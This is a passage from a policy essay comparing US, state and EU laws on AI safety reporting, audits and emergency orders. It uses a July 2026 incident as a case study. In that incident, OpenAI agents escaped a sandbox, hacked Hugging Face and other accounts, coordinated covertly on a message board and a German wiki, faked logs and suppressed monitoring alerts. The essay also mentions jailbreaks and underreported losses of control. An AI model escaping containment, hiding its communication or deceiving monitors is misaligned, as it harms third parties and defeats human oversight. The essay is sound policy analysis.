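Because the federal bill counts spending, it would cover some companies that are exempt from the states' heavier duties. A new laboratory that had spent $2 billion over three years but earned only $100 million would be a large developer under the bill but not under the state laws, because its annual revenue would be far below their $500 million threshold.

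A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would administer most of the Act. This official could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to amend the Act to cover them.

#### Transparency and incident reports

Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report would include the catastrophic-risk assessments the developer carried out under its safety framework, their results, and how far outsiders took part in them. Only large developers must have such a framework, so a smaller one might have no assessments to include. A company that released a model under confidentiality for security reasons could send its report to the Under Secretary and delay publication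 until a wider release. This would suit a limited release like that of Anthropic's first Mythos model.

The term "red-teaming" appears only in the bill's section on state laws, which would stop states from requiring developers to disclose their red-team results for catastrophic risks. The federal transparency report would cover the results of risk assessments in general. A developer could include detailed findings from attacks, but the bill does not list them separately.

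The bill would let developers redact reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their methods of preventing risks. They would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted text for at least five years and send the Under Secretary a complete copy. The bill would also forbid developers from knowingly making false or misleading statements in transparency reports, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

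The bill defines incidents more broadly than California's law does. Stolen weights and a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no deaths or injuries came to light, so California's category for loss of control probably would not cover the case. The federal category could cover it, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred, or alert the police within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

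A jailbreak by itself would not be an incident under this definition. The Amazon researchers who jailbroke Claude Fable 5, for example, did not steal its weights or cause a catastrophe. Unless the jailbreak amounted to a loss of control, which seems unlikely, Anthropic would not have had to report it within 72 hours. The finding might still have appeared later in an audit or risk assessment.

#### Audits and verification

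The annual audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. Suppose the framework promised that two specialists would attack each new model for a day, and they did. The developer would pass this part of the audit, even if any competent attacker would need a week to find the important weaknesses. In the licensed assessment, by contrast, the verification organisation could conclude that one day was too short.

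The organisation would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were adequate. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. If a model had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $100 million. Expected benefits of $1 billion would be ten times as large. The bill gives no method for valuing deaths in such a calculation, or for estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

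Neither kind of reviewer would automatically have to red team the model. Both would get access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for their work. An organisation applying for a licence would have to submit its proposed test methods to the Under Secretary. The government could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, check fixes or respond to an incident.

An assessment report would follow a fixed schedule:

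1. The organisation sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least once every six months.
2. Within 14 days, the developer explains how it will carry out the recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the organisation gives its opinion on whether the developer's response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the government its response with the organisation's opinion.

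The government would receive the original report directly, so the developer could not change the conclusions first, as a company with a contractual right to approve the report might. The developer could still redact the public copy, but the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could call for a review of excessive redactions.

The bill would bar an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other. The developer could pay the auditor, but not on terms that depended on the result. Verification organisations would have to show they were independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and could lose it if models they had verified proved inadequately protected. They would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury.

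#### Emergency orders

If an organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. With or without a referral, the Secretary could issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.

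The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding of imminent risk. Apart from constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. Only the federal courts in Washington, DC could hear the case.

An order could cover modified versions of a model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. This would matter for open-weight models, although officials would have no practical way to find and delete every downloaded copy.

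Under the bill, these orders would become the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were not orders of this kind. If the bill had been law and the government had imposed the controls because of such a risk, Anthropic could have challenged them in court, but the government could have argued that it had another reason.

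Violating an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Most other violations would carry fines of up to $1 million each, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A transparency report that was 30 days late could therefore cost a developer up to $30 million. California also limits fines to $1 million per violation but does not multiply them by the day.

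#### State laws and whistleblowers

The bill would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets, though the word "new" might leave room to argue that existing laws survive. States could still pass rules on subjects such as child protection and their own use of AI.

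The timing could also leave a gap. The bill's limits on the states would apply as soon as it became law, because it sets no later start date for them. Large developers would have up to a year to publish a framework and arrange an audit, and the government would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. Assessments by verification organisations could start later still, because their deadline falls at least a year after the government issues the first suitable licence.

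In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the limits on state laws and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations of the Act. The June draft had included whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong commentary, notes that employees could still report critical safety incidents, because the bill's confidential reporting system would be open to the public. They would not be protected from being fired for doing so.

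#### Status in December 2026

The House referred the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of its Democratic sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new rules on containing models during tests. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) connects his push for containment rules to the attack on Hugging Face. By September 17, none of the AI bills that had passed House committees over the summer had reached the floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

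Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill on November 19, with the full text still to come, according to Targeted News Service. The provisions above are from the July bill, and the sponsors may have changed them. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and if it hasn't passed the bill by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Rival federal proposals

A House bill from June 25, 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's incident reports, by contrast, follow an event. Under a duty to report capabilities, a developer that found in testing that its model could give expert help with a biological weapon would have to report this even if no incident had occurred.

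Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. The Energy Department would run the tests itself, including adversarial tests by red teams, and developers could not release an advanced model without taking part. They would have to give the department materials such as the model's code, training data and weights on request. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Officials would have first-hand evidence about a model instead of its developer's account, but they would need enough skilled testers to avoid delaying every release.

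In October 2026 a draft AI safety bill from Anthropic became public. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the company had been showing it to lawmakers in confidence. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as in the FRONTIER Act's audits, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

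The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The proposed FRONTIER Act uses the same damage and casualty thresholds but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some crimes a model might commit without human oversight.

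A larger difference is who could stop a model. Under Anthropic's bill, a federal judge would decide, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order immediately, and the developer could go to court later. Anthropic's approach would protect companies better against a mistaken or political order, but a dangerous model could remain available while the government prepared its case. Anthropic's bill would also require evaluators only to register, whereas the FRONTIER Act's verification organisations would need a licence that the government could revoke.

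Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. The second criticism also partly applies to the FRONTIER Act, because its emergency orders would replace other federal powers to act on the same grounds. But those orders would take effect without a judge's approval.

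The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). None of the federal proposals described here had become law by early December 2026.

### Where developers stand

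The Decoder reports in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* that Anthropic supported the laws in all three states. In June 2026 the company argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. It opposed federal limits on state laws unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aeroplanes and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards.

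Anthropic said its October draft represented the proposals it had made in June. The draft would have let the government block a model only if the danger was imminent and severe. That is less strict than Amodei's comparison to aviation might suggest, since an aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft without evidence that a crash is imminent.

OpenAI also supported the Illinois bill, according to Particle News, while trade groups warned about legal liability, unclear standards and the effects on open-source work. OpenAI had taken a different approach to California's law, urging Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as meeting the state's requirements if they had signed the EU code or agreed to safety testing with the federal government. That would have spared companies some duplicate reports but made the state rely on documents and tests that its residents might never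 see.

### The duties compared

The table summarises the main duties. For the two bills, it shows the versions their sponsors first introduced.

| Law or bill | What developers report | To whom | When | Who verifies it | What is public | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Training plans, protection of weights, red-team results | Commerce Department | Continuing; the proposed rule would have made it quarterly | No outside verifier | Nothing | For wilful refusal, up to $10,000, a year in prison or both |
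| EU AI Act and code of practice | Adversarial testing, risk assessments, serious incidents | AI Office | Model reports by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators | Summaries where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, risk summaries, incidents | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Risk summaries by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No outside auditor | Framework and transparency reports, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |
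| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety framework, risk summaries, incidents | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Risk summaries by release; incidents within 72 hours | No outside auditor | Framework and transparency reports, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315, from 2027 | Safety framework, risk summaries, incidents | The public, the emergency management agency and the attorney general | Incidents within 72 hours; audits every year from 2028 | An independent auditor | Framework and transparency reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
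| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Safety framework, risk assessments, incidents, internal use | The public and the Commerce Department | Transparency reports by release; incidents within 72 hours; internal use every three months | An auditor for large developers, plus a licensed organisation for very large ones | Framework, transparency reports, and redacted audits and assessments | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
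| Hawley–Blumenthal (bill) | Code, data, weights and other information on request | Energy Department | Before release | Energy Department, through its own tests | No public report from the developer | At least $1 million per day |

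## Whether mandatory reporting adds accountability

Supporters of reporting laws expect them to make developers more accountable for their models. The public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a company and its regulator. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. According to *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, scholars usually treat these as successive steps, and the consequences can be good or bad for the actor.

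A duty to report secures only an explanation. The other parts of Bovens's definition of accountability depend on the forum's powers and on whether it uses them. Suppose the publisher of the exam chatbot has to send its red-team results to an exam board. If the board can only file the report, the process ends with the publisher's explanation. If the board can demand the transcripts of the successful attacks, it can check that explanation. If it can also find the tests inadequate and bar schools from using the chatbot until the publisher repeats them, the relationship meets Bovens's full definition.

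### The case for a duty to report

Without mandatory reporting, governments have few ways to learn what developers know. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that developers are usually the first to use their most capable models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions. They expect the gap between internal and public models to grow. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, say lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. On this view, a law such as California's SB 53 is worth having partly because it produces evidence for later laws.

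A duty to report also gives a developer's statements legal weight. A company that publishes a system card voluntarily can often leave out an awkward result without writing anything false. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6.2, for example, mentioned a decline in jailbreak resistance without giving its size. Omitting that figure would be a violation if a law required it.

SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements, but lawmakers softened this rule before passing the bill. According to a California Assembly analysis, they exempted reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exemption makes sense because estimates of catastrophic risk are so uncertain, but it also makes overconfident risk assessments hard to punish.

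Regular reports let officials compare a developer's record over time. Suppose a company's testers find four universal jailbreaks in 400 hours in the spring and four in 1,600 hours in the autumn. The safeguards have probably improved, since each jailbreak took four times as long to find on average. The number of jailbreaks alone would not show this difference.

Another argument for mandatory reporting is that it protects companies that would disclose accidents voluntarily. If two developers each have ten accidents in testing and only one publishes them, customers and prosecutors will see ten accidents at one company and none at the other. If both had to report, they would see ten at each. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping containment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past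 California's AI Law*. The lack of disclosures from other developers did not show that their models had stayed contained. In September, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Meta had since disclosed unauthorised actions by its agents.

### Objections and replies

A duty to report problems can discourage a developer from looking for them. If one attack in 1,000 works, a team that makes 10,000 attempts should expect to report about ten successes, while a team that makes 500 has a 61% chance of reporting none. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies will have a reason to skip or weaken their risk assessments if the law requires them to report the results but sets no minimum standard for the work. The law can reduce this problem by setting one, as the EU's code of practice does, and by making developers report their effort along with their findings, but rules about how long to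 test can't make testers imaginative. A fall in reported problems could mean that the models have become safer, that the developer is monitoring them less, or that the models have become better at hiding what they do.

The results also lack a common standard. Two success rates can differ because the tests used different goals, judges or numbers of attempts, so an official who ranked companies by their reported rates could easily get the order wrong. A reporting law can do without a single score and instead require the facts needed to interpret a result, such as the model version, the testers' access and the judge's error rate.

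*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that proposals for incident reporting differ in design and sometimes have conflicting aims. When the paper's survey ended in July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. The European Commission published a standard form that November, so companies that report in the EU at least answer the same questions.

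Even a good report achieves little if the agency receiving it lacks the staff to understand it or the power to act. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, raised this objection to SB 53 before the law took effect. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) observes that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement relies on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Arnold and Llerena accept much of this. They want agencies to have investigative powers and to share reports with officials and outside auditors who can assess them. Some state laws restrict the sharing of reports on internal models, though these reports may contain the information that matters most to national security.

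Secret reports don't inform the public. Under SB 53, for example, California keeps summaries of the risks from internal models confidential. Supporters can reply that an agency can still hold companies to account in private, as a tax office does, if it can question and fine them. But outsiders can't tell whether a secretive agency is doing its job. The agency could address this without exposing trade secrets by publishing how many reports it received, when they arrived and what it did about them.

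Reports may also expose dangerous details. The GAO withheld parts of its chatbot tests for this reason, and a government file of unfixed jailbreaks would attract thieves. However, an official can often judge a finding from the kind of harm, its severity and the retest result, without seeing the wording of the attack. Too much secrecy also limits outside scrutiny. After OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, outside experts and employees of rival companies quickly raised many of the questions that investigators needed to answer.

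Developers bear the cost of reporting, and a fixed cost is hardest on small companies. A report that costs $200,000 to prepare would take 0.04% of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million, but 4% if it earns $5 million. State laws therefore place their heavier duties on large developers. Arnold and Llerena also suggest that a company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice and a full report later, and that it could include less urgent incidents in a periodic report.

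The last objection is that companies may be more candid when they share information voluntarily. A lawyer who expects a prosecutor to read a report will remove every admission that the law doesn't require. Existing state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary, and OpenAI's voluntary accounts of the Hugging Face attack went far beyond that. But the company decides how much a voluntary account discloses. Lawmakers can combine the two approaches by requiring a basic report and protecting people who add to it.

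The European Commission states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This makes reporting less risky for the company, though officials can still act on the facts in the report.

### Red teaming as one measure among several

Red teaming can't provide accountability by itself, however fully a developer reports it. Friedler, Singh and colleagues made this argument in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a 2023 policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, after watching that year's DEF CON contest.

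The challenge to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number drew more than 2,000 submissions, more than 1,000 of which succeeded. Everyone could agree on what counted as success. Red teaming is much less suited to questions without an agreed answer, such as whether a model is fair. The contest also couldn't uncover kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated, because the organisers had set the challenges in advance.

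Friedler and her co-authors recommended using red teaming alongside impact assessments, outside audits and public consultation. They wanted outsiders to have access to the system and testers to state openly what their exercise could not assess. They also urged organisations to set aside staff and money for repairs before testing began.

If an employer uses a chatbot to screen job applicants, a red team might discover how to make it insult someone. An impact assessment would examine which applicants it rejects and how they can appeal, and a consultation would find out whether people want a chatbot to make such decisions at all. A law that made the employer publish its red-team results would provide the disclosure called for in the brief but leave these questions unanswered. The brief also warned against treating red teaming as a seal of approval, a danger that Feffer and colleagues later described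 as "security theater".

A July 2026 criticism of the FRONTIER Act is that officials would have little power to investigate the reports they receive. As introduced, the bill would require developers to report incidents but would not give the officials receiving the reports power to subpoena witnesses or demand documents. A report would only have to include the date, the reason the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use of a model, unless officials later required more by regulation. In Bovens's terms, the developer would have to explain itself to a forum with little power to question it.

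The criticism is fair for smaller developers but weaker for the largest ones. Their licensed verification organisations could obtain much of the information a subpoena would, though they could not compel a reluctant witness to testify.

### The comparison with aviation

Aviation shows how a system can encourage people to report mistakes and still investigate them properly. In the United States, a pilot who makes a mistake that doesn't cause an accident can report it in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate pilots. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties if the pilot reported the mistake within ten days and it was neither deliberate nor criminal.

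The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, and it publishes the probable cause and recommends changes. It can't punish anyone or change the rules; the regulator does that. Because separate bodies collect reports, investigate accidents and impose penalties, a pilot can speak freely to those that collect reports or investigate without being punished by them.

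The FRONTIER Act's confidential reporting system resembles the part of the aviation system that NASA runs, but the bill creates no equivalent of the accident investigators. In 2022 the US government set up a similar investigative body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board published a thorough investigation of a break-in at Microsoft in 2024, but it had no subpoena power and existed only by executive order. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, while it was still investigating a Chinese intrusion into telephone networks. An AI investigator would be harder to dissolve if Congress established it by law.

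Parts of the aviation model would not work well for AI. There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often identify a company even if its name were removed from a report. Waiving the penalty for a pilot's slip is also different from waiving it for a company that saved money on safeguards, so the protection might suit individual employees better than their employers. Investigators always learn of an airliner crash, but an AI agent can misbehave for weeks without anyone outside the company knowing.

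### Disclosure after the Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 was a hard test of these arguments. During an internal evaluation of hacking ability, with the usual cyber filters switched off, OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers. The table shows how the facts became public, according to KQED, OpenAI (2026), Mission Local and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

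| Date | Who disclosed it | What people outside learned |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An autonomous agent had broken into its systems, taking more than 17,000 actions |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible, including one it had not released |
| July 28 | OpenAI | The models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services |
| August 26 | OpenAI, and separately METR with Redwood Research | About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack |
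| November 16 | California's attorney general | OpenAI had allegedly told investigators of more than 80 losses of control over agents in testing, but had made only 27 public |

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was the first to disclose it. The company had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. In late July, Hugging Face followed up with a 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with a seven-point update from OpenAI. OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's report and promised a fuller account of its own, which it published in August.

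These voluntary disclosures were valuable because nobody outside OpenAI could have known that an unreleased prototype had taken part, and because the company invited independent researchers to study what the agents had done. But OpenAI limited what the researchers could study. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and repaired them.

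The researchers could therefore explain the agents' behaviour much better than the company's conduct. The details Arnold and Llerena listed as still missing in July included whether earlier incidents should have warned OpenAI, how long it took to detect the breach, and how quickly it told those affected. A regulator would need these answers to judge whether the company had been careless.

### What the state laws produced

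At a legislative hearing on August 10, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" that would have required OpenAI to report it under state law. The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect later, define a critical safety incident the same way.

Arnold and Llerena explain why the case was doubtful. The attack injured nobody, so it could count only under the category for models that deceive their developers. That category excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, but the exception probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed a test of hacking in a closed environment, not of deceiving OpenAI or attacking a real company.

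In July it was unclear whether the agents had used deception. The evidence became stronger on August 26, when METR reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That was 16 days after the hearing, so the official's answer didn't take METR's finding into account. The requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk is still the hardest to meet, because the attack did limited financial damage.

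The example shows a circular problem in the law. A developer has to report an incident only if the model deceived the developer and the risk was high enough, but it may take an investigation to establish whether there was deception. A simpler trigger, such as any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, would avoid this problem. It would also produce more reports of minor incidents, which is tolerable if each report is short.

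State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual outside audits. Wiener's claim cannot be tested, and he was running for Congress on his record when he made it. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to change as threats did. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53.

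It is also hard to tell whether developers are obeying the current law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying. In September, Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control.

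The accusation supports both sides of the argument, whether or not it is correct. An outside group could make it because OpenAI had publicly committed to the assessments. But it came from a private watchdog, not the state, which is how ARI had expected enforcement to work.

### What the European rules produced

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that in Europe, by contrast, the same break-in was reportable under the AI Act. They note that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

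One reason for doubt is that the Act exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it's unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. The Hugging Face attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, but an attack by unreleased models alone might be harder to bring under the Act.

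A second case showed how little the public may learn from a confidential report. OpenAI's agents had occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5, weeks after its leaders had learned of it. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission later confirmed that it had received a report but would not give the date. Without the date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

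In a third case, known as "RubyGems", OpenAI filed no formal report, according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The AI Office nevertheless knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presents the missing report as a failure to follow the rules, but also notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

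The AI Office has gone further than California's emergency office in questioning companies. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts the Euronews story. It sent the companies formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

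This is the clearest sign so far that a legal duty can add something to voluntary disclosure, since a company can ignore a journalist's questions but risks a fine if it gives the AI Office incomplete answers. The later steps in Bovens's definition have not yet happened in public. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies and reported no finding or penalty.

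### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Governments can also obtain this information under laws not specific to AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* connects the subpoena to a series of incidents. Bonta sued on November 16.

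The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and creating a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. Even 1,000 proven violations by each would cost only $5 million in total, so the court order and the loss of profits could matter much more.

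The complaint's figures on undisclosed incidents matter most to the debate on reporting. If Xinhua's account is right, OpenAI had published about a third or less of the incidents it acknowledged under investigation. That would be strong evidence that compulsory questioning reveals facts that companies leave out of voluntary reports. But the figures are still the state's allegation, and they don't show how serious the unpublished incidents were. Many may have been brief escapes that harmed nobody.

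OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, and to its new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta does use the company's disclosures against it in the complaint. He cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report a month later which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Prosecutors would have had less to quote from a rival that published neither, and a common duty to report is meant to solve this problem.

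Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General said in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI had stated that the model was an internal prototype it never meant to release. Officials who depend on public accounts can easily get such details wrong.

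The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Mission Local reported that members of Congress had also asked OpenAI for important records, with little success.

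State reporting laws mostly don't make companies answer questions or face consequences. Subpoenas and lawsuits can, but they reach one company at a time, and an investigator first needs a reason to suspect something. Bonta's office began investigating after Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the attack. If the agents had broken into a company that failed to notice, and OpenAI had kept quiet, the attorney general would probably not have learned of the attack through California's reporting law.
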